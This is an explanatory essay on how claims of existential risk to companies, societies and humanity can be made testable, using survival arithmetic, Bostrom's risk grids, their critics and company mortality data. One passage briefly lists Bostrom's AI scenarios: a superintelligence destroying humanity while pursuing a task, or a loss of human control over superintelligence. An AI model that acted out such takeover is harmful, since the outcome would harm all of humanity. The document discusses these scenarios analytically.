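# What existential risk means for a company, a society and humanity, and how to test claims about each

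## What a claim of existential risk has to specify

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers mostly use the phrase in that sense, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to popularise. In business, it means the much smaller risk that a company or an industry will not survive. People use the phrase in both senses when discussing AI, and they also apply it to whole societies, which can break down while most of their members live on. The meaning affects what evidence is available. Thousands of companies have failed and hundreds of states have collapsed, so researchers can count how often this happens and look for causes, but they have no past cases of human extinction to study.

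Two statements from the autumn of 2026 show how differently people use the term "existential". In October Jim Lanzone, the chief executive of Yahoo, told a conference in New York that AI search had become an "existential issue" for digital publishers. According to TheWrap's *Yahoo CEO Warns AI Poses 'Existential' Threat to Publishers*, Lanzone complained that AI products use publishers' articles to answer questions without sending readers to their sites. A month earlier Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, had put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* covered the uproar that followed, and Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, wrote of an "existential threat to humanity".

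If Lanzone is right, some publishers will close, their staff will look for other work, and readers will get their news elsewhere or get less of it. The event that Hubinger fears would leave no staff or readers. Extinction would end every publisher, but publishers can close without humanity going extinct, and a publisher's traffic figures are very poor evidence about whether humanity will survive. The Information's newsletter *AI Executives Fret About Existential Threat AI Poses—to Publishers* put the two risks side by side as a joke.

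### The five parts of a testable claim

For evidence to count for or against a claim of this kind, whoever makes it has to name five things:

- the bearer, meaning the company, society or humanity whose existence is at risk
- the terminal outcome, which the bearer does not survive or cannot recover from
- the cause
- the probability
- the period within which the outcome would come

Hubinger's statement has all five: humanity, the death of every human, AI, more than 10%, ten years. Most statements have fewer.

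Lanzone spoke of publishers in general, and cited traffic losses of 60% to 70% without saying which publishers had suffered them or over how long. It is therefore unclear whether the threat is to particular publishers or to the whole industry. The two are different, because an industry can survive after most of its firms fail, and a firm whose industry disappears can sell something else. The sell-off of software shares in February 2026 raised the same problem. The Straits Times' *$1 trillion wipe-out* reported that investors were asking whether software businesses could survive an "existential threat" from AI, and presumably some could and some could not. A claim about one company is easier to check. Firstpost's *Satya Nadella says he's 'haunted' by AI threat* (2025) described Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as concerned that Microsoft itself might not survive the AI era. His cautionary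 example was Digital Equipment Corporation, a once-dominant computer maker that no longer exists.

A rival, Compaq, bought Digital in 1998, so the company did not simply shut down. Whether a company dies when another buys it depends on the definition, which the speaker has to choose beforehand. Sometimes "existential" does not refer to an ending at all. Kate Smaje, a senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, called AI "existential for our profession" and then "an existential good for us". Landymore, in *McKinsey Terrified as It Realizes AI Can Do Its Job Perfectly*, adds that advice on AI brings in 40% of the firm's revenue. Smaje seems to use "existential" to mean little more than "very important".

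Claims about humanity have this problem too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could cover extinction, a dictatorship, or a disaster from which people recover in thirty years. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a 2020 blog post, describes researchers' disagreement over what "existential risk" should cover. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, uses the term only for extinction and puts other very bad outcomes under "societal-scale risks", because people can argue endlessly about which futures are as bad as extinction but much less about what extinction is. Bostrom's wider definition also includes futures in which humans survive but can never get back to anything good. The choice of definition affects how forecasts are classified. Paul Christiano,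 who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it without better methods of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and thinks that most people could then die. Under Critch's definition, that would be an existential catastrophe only if everyone died.

"AI" is usually too broad to serve as the cause. A software vendor might fail because its customers switch to AI tools, because its own AI system does something ruinous, or because lenders are frightened. Los Angeles Times' *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* (2026) reported that more than $17.7 billion of loans to US technology companies had fallen to distressed prices within four weeks. A company that cannot refinance its debt may fail before it loses any customers to AI. Nadella was more exact about the cause in a July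 2026 television interview, saying that firms that do not keep control of the data and context they feed to outside AI models "will not remain a firm because you've essentially outsourced your thinking". Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Warns That Companies Embracing AI Could Drive Themselves Out of Business*, points out that Microsoft sells the hosting such firms would need. Nadella's claim still has a bearer, an outcome and a cause, but no probability or date. Like Christiano's, it is also conditional, so it can be tested only on firms that lack that control.

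A claim of existential risk also has to specify a probability, and the word "could" doesn't. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September uproar, wrote that AI's own developers think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. That sentence gives a time period, but "could" fits a chance of one in a million as well as one in two. Hubinger's reply, which Hindustan Times' *Trump dismisses AI could 'kill us all' warning* quotes, gave a figure of ">10% within the next decade". That is only a lower bound, so someone who thinks the chance is 60% could also have written it.

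Now take the sentence "AI is an existential threat to our business", and suppose that the speaker runs a company selling contract-review software to law firms. (The February sell-off began when Anthropic released a tool for legal work.) A testable version might read:

> There is a 20% chance that by 31 December 2031 this company will have gone into liquidation because its customers replaced its product with general-purpose AI tools, and that without those tools it would still be trading.

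The 20% is invented, and a real speaker would have to defend it. But on 1 January 2032 anyone can look up whether the company has gone into liquidation. The cause given after "because" is harder to check, and so is the probability, since the claim gave the company an 80% chance of surviving and its survival wouldn't prove the claim wrong. Evidence can make a claim like this more or less credible by degrees, and simple arithmetic is enough to calculate by how much.

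### Hazard, survival and a clean record

The hazard rate, written λ, is the chance per unit of time that something still in existence ends. Each year's hazard falls only on whatever has survived the years before. If a hundred companies face a 10% chance of failure each year, about ten fail in the first year, and about nine of the remaining ninety in the second. Run the same reasoning over shorter and shorter intervals and, for a constant hazard, it becomes the survival formula

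S(t) = exp(−λt)

where S(t) is the probability of still existing after t years.

| Hazard per year | Chance of surviving 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 5% | 95.1% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 36.8% | under 0.01% |

The formula can also convert a probability over several years into a yearly hazard. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years means S(10) = 0.9, which gives an average hazard of λ = −ln(0.9)/10, or about 1.05% a year. Hubinger gave no yearly figures, and anyone who mainly fears systems that do not exist yet will put less of the risk in the next twelve months and more in later years. If the hazard changes from year to year, the sum of the yearly hazards replaces λt.

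A record with no endings in it can still put an upper bound on the hazard. If the hazard is a constant λ per year, the chance of seeing no endings in T years of observation is exp(−λT). That chance falls to 5% when λT is about 3, because exp(−3) is roughly 0.05. Any constant hazard above 3/T would therefore have produced such a record less than one time in twenty, so statisticians take 3/T as the 95% upper bound, a result known as the rule of three. The true hazard may be far lower.

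T is the observation time summed across all cases. One company that has lasted 30 years gives a bound of 10% a year. A hundred companies that all last three years give 300 company-years and a bound of 1% a year, provided they fail independently. If all hundred depend on the same AI model, and a fault in it could make them all fail together, they are closer to one observation than to a hundred.

Because humanity is a single bearer, T grows by only one year each year. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Four years without extinction since then put the upper bound on the hazard at 0.75 a year, which corresponds to a 53% chance of extinction in any given year. Nobody believes the risk is that large, but the reasons for rejecting it have to come from evidence other than those four years.

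### What would have happened anyway

Suppose that before AI tools arrived, 4% of vendors like the contract-software company failed each year (another invented figure). Over five years S(5) = exp(−0.2), or about 82%, so 18% of them would have failed. That 18% is the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a comparable group before anyone considers the suspected cause. It depends on the group chosen, since small young vendors and large listed ones may fail at different rates.

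With a base rate of 18%, the vendor's failure alone would be weak evidence about the effect of AI. The rewritten claim covers only failures that would not have happened without the AI tools, which come on top of the 18%. If it held for each of a hundred such vendors, and AI rescued none of the 18 that would have failed anyway, about 38 would fail by the end of 2031 instead of 18. A researcher could hope to detect a gap of that size.

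The counterfactual is what would have happened without the suspected cause. Nobody observes it directly, and people with a stake in the answer assume whatever suits them. McKinsey's workforce shrank from 45,000 to 40,000 over 18 months while the firm deployed about 12,000 AI agents. Landymore reports that the firm denies AI was the reason. The headcounts are consistent with that denial, but also with AI being the reason. Deciding between the two would require an estimate of how many people McKinsey would have employed without the agents, perhaps based on similar firms that adopted AI later.

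### How far evidence should move a belief

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds of a starting belief by this ratio gives the new odds. A belief of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and evidence three times as probable if the claim is true changes those odds to 3 to 99, or about 3%. For someone who starts at 30%, the same evidence changes odds of 30 to 70 into 90 to 70, or about 56%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is, yet one ends up thinking the claim more likely than not while the other still thinks it very unlikely.

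Evidence with a likelihood ratio of three is hard to find. The February sell-off, as evidence that AI will destroy established software companies, probably has a ratio not much above one. Share prices would probably fall if the claim were true, but they would also fall if investors merely expected slower growth, or if people sold because others were selling, which is how one analyst in the Los Angeles Times report explained part of the fall. A ratio of 1.2 would raise a belief of 30% to 34%. Customers leaving for AI products would be much stronger evidence, but two leading vendors, ServiceNow and Salesforce, had reported no such losses at the time.

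Survival is also evidence, but it is weak evidence about small hazards. If one claim is that a bearer has a 1% chance of ending each year, and another is that its risk is practically nil, the probability of surviving one year is 99% under the first and practically 100% under the second. A year of survival therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 0.99, and someone who held the 1% claim with 30% confidence should now hold it with 29.8%. The ratio falls to one third after about 110 years of survival, and it takes 300 years for the rule of three to give 1% a year as the 95% upper bound on the risk. Survival is stronger evidence about large hazards, since a single year would halve the odds on a claim that the risk is 50% a year.

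By late summer 2026 some commentators considered the question about software companies settled. Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, called the sell-off a misguided panic. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Disrupting Software Companies—but Not as Fast as Many Feared* (2026) found that Salesforce and Workday were financially strong even as their shares fell sharply. Seven months of good results are strong evidence against a prediction of collapse by the summer, but much weaker evidence against a prediction about 2031.

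Companies that are still trading don't count as evidence against a claim with no period, because any of them may fail later. Such a claim is also nearly empty. In the survival formula, S(t) shrinks towards zero for every constant hazard above zero, so over unlimited time the end is certain with or without AI. The Straits Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the fear that AI would replace software and said that "time will prove itself". That dispute can be tested over time only if someone on either side names a year.

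## Bostrom's scales of scope and severity, and where a company fits

Once a claim has a stated bearer and terminal outcome, readers can compare it with other claims by how many people it concerns and how badly they would fare. Bostrom (2002) proposed a scheme for doing this in *Existential Risks*, the paper that gave "existential risk" its philosophical sense. He describes a risk by its scope (the size of the group at risk), its intensity (how badly the event would hurt each person in the group) and its probability. Scope and intensity form a grid of six cells.

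| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X (existential risk) |

An endurable outcome may involve great destruction, but people recover from it or find ways to cope. A terminal outcome kills them or permanently limits them so much that they can't live the life they wanted. In the personal row, car theft is endurable and a fatal car crash is terminal. Bostrom also counts permanent severe brain injury and life imprisonment as terminal, even though the person survives.

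In the local row, a recession is endurable because it ends, whereas a genocide is terminal because it can destroy a whole people, as happened to several Native American nations. Permanent enslavement is also terminal, although the enslaved people are still alive. The global row covers all of humankind and its successors. Bostrom's endurable examples there include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from them. The groups that such a Reich persecuted might not recover, and for them the outcome would be terminal. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan could likewise be terminal for the cities it hit but endurable for humanity. The same event can therefore belong in several cells, depending on which group is considered.

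The cell marked X holds risks that are both global and terminal, which Bostrom calls existential risks. If one occurred, it would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Probability doesn't appear on the grid, but Bostrom judges it by what people knew at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because nobody could rule out the disaster then and people have to decide with the knowledge they have. On this view, later proof that the disaster was impossible doesn't make the earlier worry unreasonable.

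### The larger grid of 2013

Eleven years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom published a fifteen-cell grid. He renamed intensity "severity" and the terminal column "crushing".

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | Destruction of one original Picasso | Destruction of cultural heritage | X (existential risk) |
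| Trans-generational | Loss of one species of beetle | Dark age | Ageing |
| Global | Warming by 0.01°C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |

A trans-generational risk affects humanity for many generations, and a pan-generational one affects all or almost all future generations. A crushing outcome causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. Existential risks are now those that are both crushing and pan-generational. Beyond these categories, Bostrom allows for a "cosmic" scope and a "hellish" severity (conditions worse than death), but doesn't explore them.

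Ageing probably prompted the extra rows. It kills everyone, so it looks global and terminal on the 2002 grid, yet humanity continues because people have children. Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, suspects that this is why a transgenerational row appeared in an intermediate grid in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Bostrom had already granted in a footnote to the 2002 paper that if a good future has to include the people alive today, the 150,000 daily deaths are part of an existential disaster already under way.

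The new rows also changed how the grid handles time. The 2002 grid classed a ten-year Reich as endurable because it would end. The 2013 grid classes a short-lived global tyranny as crushing because it ruins the lives of the people under it, and accounts for its short duration under scope, which is only global.

The 2013 grid also marks out a wider region of global catastrophic risks, which do serious harm worldwide whether or not humanity could recover. Writers set very different thresholds for this category. Bostrom and Ćirković set theirs at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, according to Baum's (2009) review of their 2008 book. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of AI risks that reprints Bostrom's grid, calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, which is more than 800 million people. Humanity could still recover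 from a disaster that passed either threshold.

### Ways for humanity to lose its future

Existential risk covers more than extinction, and Bostrom has twice divided it into classes. The names of the 2002 classes echo a T. S. Eliot poem in which the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper". The classes refer to posthumanity, by which Bostrom means a society of beings who, through technology, have far greater abilities and longer lives than people have now.

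- **Bangs:** intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, either accidental or deliberate.
- **Crunches:** human life continues, but something permanently stops it from developing into posthumanity.
- **Shrieks:** posthumanity arrives, but in a form that achieves only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value.

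AI can lead to more than one of Bostrom's types of existential disaster. In his example of a bang, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. In one shriek, a small group controls the first superintelligence and shapes the whole future to its own tastes. The main whimper happens more slowly. Machine intelligences can copy themselves almost instantly, so competition among them could weed out every activity that gives no competitive advantage, including play and perhaps consciousness. People who say that AI poses an existential risk may mean any of these, and evidence for one may have no bearing on another.

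The 2013 classes depend on technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that is feasible.

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because it collapses for good, levels off, or goes through collapse and recovery again and again.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity in a way that yields only a small part of the possible value, and nobody can put it right.
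- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them for ever.

Extinction no longer has to be sudden, and permanent stagnation covers most of what Bostrom used to call crunches. His two examples of whimpers are now in separate categories, with destructive competition among machine intelligences under flawed realisation and conquest by extraterrestrials under subsequent ruination. Flawed realisation also includes a future in which machines without consciousness replace people, which might be enormously rich but would have nobody to enjoy the wealth.

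Anyone who predicts permanent stagnation also has to explain why it would be permanent. Bostrom expects people to rebuild eventually, even after a complete collapse of civilisation, unless something prevents them. The 2002 paper suggests that survivors might find the easily mined coal, oil and metals already gone. A world government might also use surveillance to make its own overthrow impossible. If nothing like this prevents recovery, a collapse belongs among the endurable outcomes, however many people it kills.

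### Where a bankruptcy goes

Suppose the contract-review company from the earlier example employs 200 people and goes into liquidation in 2030. Bostrom's scope is the number of people affected, which here includes the 200 staff, some investors, and the lawyers who now need other software. They are a distinct group, so the scope is local. Most of the staff will find other jobs and most of the investors will have other investments, so the severity is endurable. The liquidation therefore belongs in the same cell as a recession in one country, though it affects far fewer people. It could be much worse for a few individuals, such as a founder who put everything into the company and never recovers, but that personal tragedy wouldn't make the outcome terminal for the other 199.

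This count does not include the company itself. A completed liquidation permanently ends the legal entity, but the grid has no place for that outcome unless someone treats the company, rather than the people, as what is harmed. Because a company is a legal person that can own property and sign contracts, one might be tempted to do this and enter its liquidation in the personal row, next to the fatal car crash.

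Adding companies to the grid would make its ranking unreliable, though. Bostrom holds that, at equal probability, risks become more serious towards the top right corner, but this is true only if every cell measures harm to the same kind of thing. If companies counted, the liquidation of a shell company with no staff would rank above the theft of a car from someone who needs it to get to work. A chief executive can correctly say that AI threatens the company's existence, but judging how bad its end would be still requires counting the people harmed.

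A takeover is harder to place on Bostrom's scales than a liquidation, because it can be unclear whether the company survived. Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life rather than as *Homo sapiens*, so descendants who had evolved or redesigned themselves into another species would still count as survivors. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues similarly that the replacement of our species need not be a catastrophe if the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. Compaq's purchase of Digital Equipment raises the same issue for a company. An employee who kept the same job under a new name might say that the company survived, while a founder who had wanted it to stay independent might disagree.

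### How the end of a company differs from the end of humanity

Other companies can replace one that fails. If a software vendor closes, its customers go to a rival, and if there is no rival, someone can start one, because the engineers and the demand are still there. Bostrom considers whether anything could replace humanity. Earth may remain habitable for another billion years or so, and a new intelligent species might evolve in that time. He thinks this is far from certain, and less likely if the catastrophe also killed the great apes. Even if one did evolve, it might lack the qualities that people have reason to value.

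When a company ends, outsiders also remain to clear up and learn from it. Creditors lend more carefully, and former employees take the lesson to their next jobs. Societies manage most dangers this way, by seeing what goes wrong, limiting the damage and improving the safeguards. Bostrom points out that this method fails for existential risks because it needs somebody to be there afterwards, and Grey and Segerie apply the point to AI.

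People can learn about some existential risks from smaller events, as astronomers study the impacts of small asteroids to estimate the chance of a large one. In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods also doubt that dangerous AI would give humanity only one chance, because this assumes a fully formed system that starts working as if overnight. If AI instead becomes dangerous in stages, people may learn from early failures, though not from the last one.

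Most countries have insolvency law to make a company's end endurable for everyone else. Limited liability caps shareholders' losses at what they invested. A liquidator sells the assets and pays creditors in the order set by law. In many countries, a court can also hold creditors off while the company reorganises. Lawmakers could design these rules because companies fail often and every failure leaves people with claims to settle.

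Finally, people have very different incentives to prevent the two risks. A company's owners gain most of the benefit of keeping it alive, so they have good reason to pay for its safety. Bostrom describes the reduction of existential risk as a public good on an extreme scale. Even a large country that paid for it would receive only a small part of the benefit, because most of those who gain are citizens of other countries or people not yet born, who can't pay towards it. He therefore expects markets to supply too little of it. Investors can also spread their money over fifty young companies and do well even if most of them fail, but humanity can't spread the risk of extinction in this way.

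### Parfit's 99% and 100%

Bostrom quotes a thought experiment that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. It compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild and have descendants for as long as Earth stays habitable. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war. With about 8.3 billion people alive today, the first war would kill about 8.2 billion, and the second would kill only 83 million more.

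Bostrom estimates the number of those descendants. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, that makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. If the survivors of the 99% war have a chance r of recovering, killing them too would end 83 million lives now and prevent, on average, r × 10¹⁶ later ones. Even if r is only 1%, the expected later loss is 10¹⁴ lives, about 12,000 times the number who die in the 99% war. Parfit's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on recovery being likely.

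The figure of 10¹⁴ depends on Bostrom's assumptions that lives usually have positive value, that their values add up, and that a life counts the same whenever it happens and whether or not the person would have existed anyway. Someone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing can reject the last assumption, and then most of the 10¹⁴ no longer counts.

Many people don't seem to share Parfit's judgement. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States about such catastrophes. Respondents wanted extinction prevented, but did not think it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction that allowed recovery. More of them found extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species. Perhaps the thought of billions of human deaths distracts people from what comes afterwards. Parfit expected to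 be in the minority, and these results don't refute him, but someone who calls AI an existential risk can't assume that listeners will take this to mean "worse than any other disaster".

Parfit's comparison seems to have a counterpart within a single company. A firm that shrinks from 5,000 employees to 50 may grow again, unlike one in liquidation. Owners care about this difference because a share is a claim on all the company's future profits, but they discount those profits. If profits are steady and an investor discounts them at 10% a year, the fraction of the company's value that comes from profits more than T years away is exp(−0.1T). That is 5% at thirty years and less than 0.01% at a hundred, so the distant future is worth almost nothing to the investor, whereas Parfit's conclusion depends on it being worth a great deal.

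The counterpart is even weaker for an industry. Suppose AI search drives 99% of the world's news publishers out of business. The remaining 1% can expand if readers come back. If they close too, the last few closures add little to the damage, because former journalists can found new publishers once it is profitable. The step from 99% to 100% would matter more if the last firms held something that nobody else could rebuild, such as the only archive of a country's newspapers, though there would still be people left to try.

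### Space and time on one axis

Torres objects that Bostrom's scope axis mixes two measures. Personal, local and global describe how many people an event affects at one time, while trans-generational describes how long the effects last. Any combination of the two is possible. A survivable mutation in a person's egg or sperm cells affects one person today and may pass to descendants indefinitely, but the larger grids have no cell for it. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, also gives the example of the bombing of Hiroshima, which was local in space but has affected several generations.

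Torres would use separate axes for space, time and intensity. An existential risk is then global in space, transgenerational in time and terminal in intensity, while ageing is global and terminal but affects each generation separately. Torres also wants "terminal" to mean that something has ended. In Bostrom's usage humanity can survive a terminal event, which is confusing because the neighbouring column is called "endurable". And an imperceptible harm is surely endurable, so it shouldn't have its own column.

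Bostrom could answer that the mixed axis doesn't affect the most important category, the corner marked X. A pan-generational risk affects all of humanity for all time, so that corner holds the same events on either scheme, at least if "terminal" keeps its wider meaning. Torres at first suggested reserving "existential risk" for events that kill everyone, but later saw reasons to include some survivable outcomes too, because a permanent global tyranny resembles extinction in that nobody recovers from it or gets to apply its lessons.

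The objection has more force for companies. A chemical firm might go bankrupt and leave poisoned ground under a town. The jobs may be back within five years, but the ground could stay dangerous for a century. "Local" describes where the harm is but not how long it lasts, so an assessment of how a company's failure affects people needs to record both.

### Whether the scheme ranks genocide too low

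Genocide is terminal but local on Bostrom's 2002 grid, so it isn't an existential risk. Schuster and Woods find this callous and think the threshold is too high to be useful, since nobody would be left to confirm that an event had met it. They quote Bostrom's remark that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst catastrophes of the past are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". They also argue that genocide does threaten the species. Drawing on Hannah Arendt, they say that those who commit it try to remake humanity permanently by removing some ways of being human, which is close to Bostrom's own phrase about curtailing potential. They cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who observes that Indigenous peoples have already lived through much of what others now dread from climate change, including ecosystem collapse and forced relocation.

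Bostrom anticipated part of the charge in his 2002 paper, where he wrote that to call a risk endurable is "evidently not to say that it is acceptable or not very serious", and that an event humanity survives may be terminal for a persecuted group. His scheme also covers some of what worries Schuster and Woods, since a genocidal regime that took over the whole world and could never be removed would count as an existential catastrophe under either of his definitions.

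That reply deals with the labels, but the criticism is also about priorities. Both papers also propose a rule of thumb, "maxipok", under which people who want to help humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom suggests that on his assumptions even the tiniest reduction in existential risk may be worth more than saving a billion lives. Anyone who follows the rule will usually rank preventing a genocide below reducing existential risk. This ranking comes from the arithmetic of future lives, which someone can reject while keeping the grid. Someone can also keep either grid without accepting the remark about ripples, which Bostrom supports with the large claim that past disasters haven't significantly changed the total of human suffering or happiness.

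Stating whose existence is at risk makes the dispute somewhat less heated. We can say that the destruction of a people is terminal for that people without taking a position on whether it matters less than something else.

### Potential needs a theory of value

Extinction is fairly easy to recognise, but "potential" is not. Torres points out that a transhumanist, who hopes that technology will carry people beyond their present limits, may see humanity's potential in endless growth and new abilities, while an anarcho-primitivist may see it in a return to hunting and gathering. The transhumanist would call a permanent end to technological progress an existential catastrophe, the anarcho-primitivist might celebrate it, and no fact would settle the matter for both. This difficulty led Andrew Critch to use the term only for extinction.

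Greaves tries to make the word precise. Potential might mean the value of the best future that is still possible. Imagine, then, a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but that has a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential, which seems wrong. Greaves concludes that the sensible measure is expected value, the average of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

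E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

where V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% would do, and that 50% would also be reasonable. Say that the future is worth 100 on average before the takeover, extinction is worth 0, life under the dictatorship is worth 2, and an overthrow would restore the full 100. The expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100, or about 3. Humanity has lost 97% of what extinction would have cost it, and the takeover counts as a catastrophe at either value of α.

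If a dictatorship secretly made itself permanent and people found out twenty years later, the discovery would lower everyone's expectations, but the catastrophe would have happened when the dictators took control. Greaves therefore prefers a version of the formula whose probabilities reflect what C would cause, leaving out what C would merely reveal.

None of this specifies V. Greaves notes that someone who adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live will probably think early extinction enormously bad. Someone who gives strong priority to preventing suffering, or who thinks humans do other animals more harm than good, may not. If extinction isn't very bad, the formula can't use it as the benchmark, and the definition needs a different one.

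Bostrom accepts that the concept of existential risk depends partly on value judgements. In the 2013 paper he says that extinction and stagnation can be identified by description alone, while flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require a judgement of value. He compares "existential risk" with "democracy", a word whose borderline cases are disputed although everyone can see that a jar of pebbles isn't one. He also argues that uncertainty about values is a reason for caution, because people who don't yet know what a good future would be should keep their options open until they know more, and an existential catastrophe would close them. This is a good argument against extinction and permanent tyranny. It is less helpful for a future that some people regard as a triumph and others as a disaster, because choosing that future closes off options and refusing it may do so too.

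A related objection is that the concept sorts futures into only two kinds. MacAskill and Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero but make every later period of history 5% worse. If a good future is worth 100 and extinction 0, refusing the government gives an expected value of 99 and accepting it gives 95, yet following maxipok would mean accepting it. Bostrom has said that the concept is most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad, and MacAskill and Assadi doubt that they are. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the article, replied that most of the permanent changes worth worrying about would remove more than 90% of the future's value, and so would be existential catastrophes themselves. Whether a given change removes 5% or 90% depends again on the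 theory of value.

Most of this trouble doesn't arise for companies, because hardly anyone defines a company's death by its lost potential, and the definition would work badly if they did. A listed company's share price is a rough public measure of its expected value. Under Greaves's formula with α at 90%, a company would count as dead if some event cut that price by more than 90%, even if it was still paying its staff and later recovered. Its creditors need a different test, because they want to know whether the company still exists and can pay them.

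## When a company counts as dead, and how often companies die

A company can still exist when it cannot pay its debts, and its business can continue after the company is gone. When people say that a company "died", they may therefore mean any of several events, such as insolvency, the end of the company's legal existence or the closure of its business.

A company is insolvent if it can't pay its debts when they fall due or, by another common test, if it owes more than it owns. It may then keep trading through a reorganisation, such as Chapter 11 bankruptcy in the United States, or go into liquidation. Both healthy and failing companies can be acquired or leave the stock exchange (delisting).

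| Event | Legal entity | Business | Jobs | Shareholders' stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvency | Survives for now | Usually carries on at first | At risk | Worth little unless the company recovers |
| Reorganisation | Usually survives | Carries on, often smaller | Some go | Usually shrinks or disappears |
| Liquidation | Ends | Stops, unless a buyer takes it on | Most go, unless a buyer keeps them | Nothing left if debts exceed assets |
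| Acquisition | Becomes a subsidiary or merges into the buyer | Usually carries on | Some may go | Turns into cash or shares in the buyer |
| Delisting | Survives | Carries on | No direct effect | Remains, but is harder to sell |

These results have exceptions. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese temple builder founded in 578 and reputedly the oldest company in the world, went into liquidation in 2006, but another construction company, Takamatsu, bought its assets and the temple building continued. A company can survive very large losses as long as somebody is willing to fund it. An article from the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI) describes Bridgetech, which built up a deficit of more than $50 million without ever earning any revenue. It kept going on private money and eventually changed its name to Global Seafood Holdings.

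The earlier claim about the contract-review company specified liquidation. If a rival bought the company in 2029 and scrapped its product, the claim would be false, even though customers would have lost the software and many staff would have lost their jobs. A claim about job losses would be more useful to someone who cares mainly about the staff's jobs.

### Sixty years of listed companies

In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) used a very broad definition of death that includes takeovers. They studied Compustat, a database of financial reports from companies listed in North America, for the years 1950 to 2009. Of its 28,853 companies, they kept the 26,561 that had reported sales. A company was "born" in the year it first reported sales in the database, which can be decades after its founding, and "died" in the year it stopped.

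About 6,900 of the companies were still alive in 2009, so their full lifespans were unknown. Statisticians call such cases right-censored. The obvious shortcut is to leave them out and average the rest, but that makes companies look too short-lived, because the ones still going tend to be the ones that last. When Daepp and colleagues fitted a curve only to companies that had both appeared and died within the period, they got a half-life of about 7 years. (The half-life is the time it takes for half of a group to die.)

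Survival analysis keeps the living companies in the calculation. A company that died after t years contributes the probability of surviving t years and then dying, and one that was still alive after t years contributes only the probability of surviving that long. If the hazard is constant, the value of λ that makes the whole record most probable is

λ = D / (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)

where D is the number of deaths and each t is the number of years for which one company appears in the record. Suppose one company dies after 4 years, another dies after 6, and a third is still trading after 20. Without the third company, the estimate is 2 deaths in 10 years, or 20% a year. With it, the estimate is 2 deaths in 30 years, or about 7%.

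On the real data, this method gave a hazard of 0.058 a year and a half-life of just under 12 years. Two other standard methods, which don't assume a constant hazard, gave half-lives of 10.5 and 10.8 years. The database records hardly any company deaths in its first twenty years, which suggests that the early records over-represent survivors. Daepp and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the years from 1975 and got a hazard of 0.051. "About a decade" is a fair summary of all the estimates that include the living companies.

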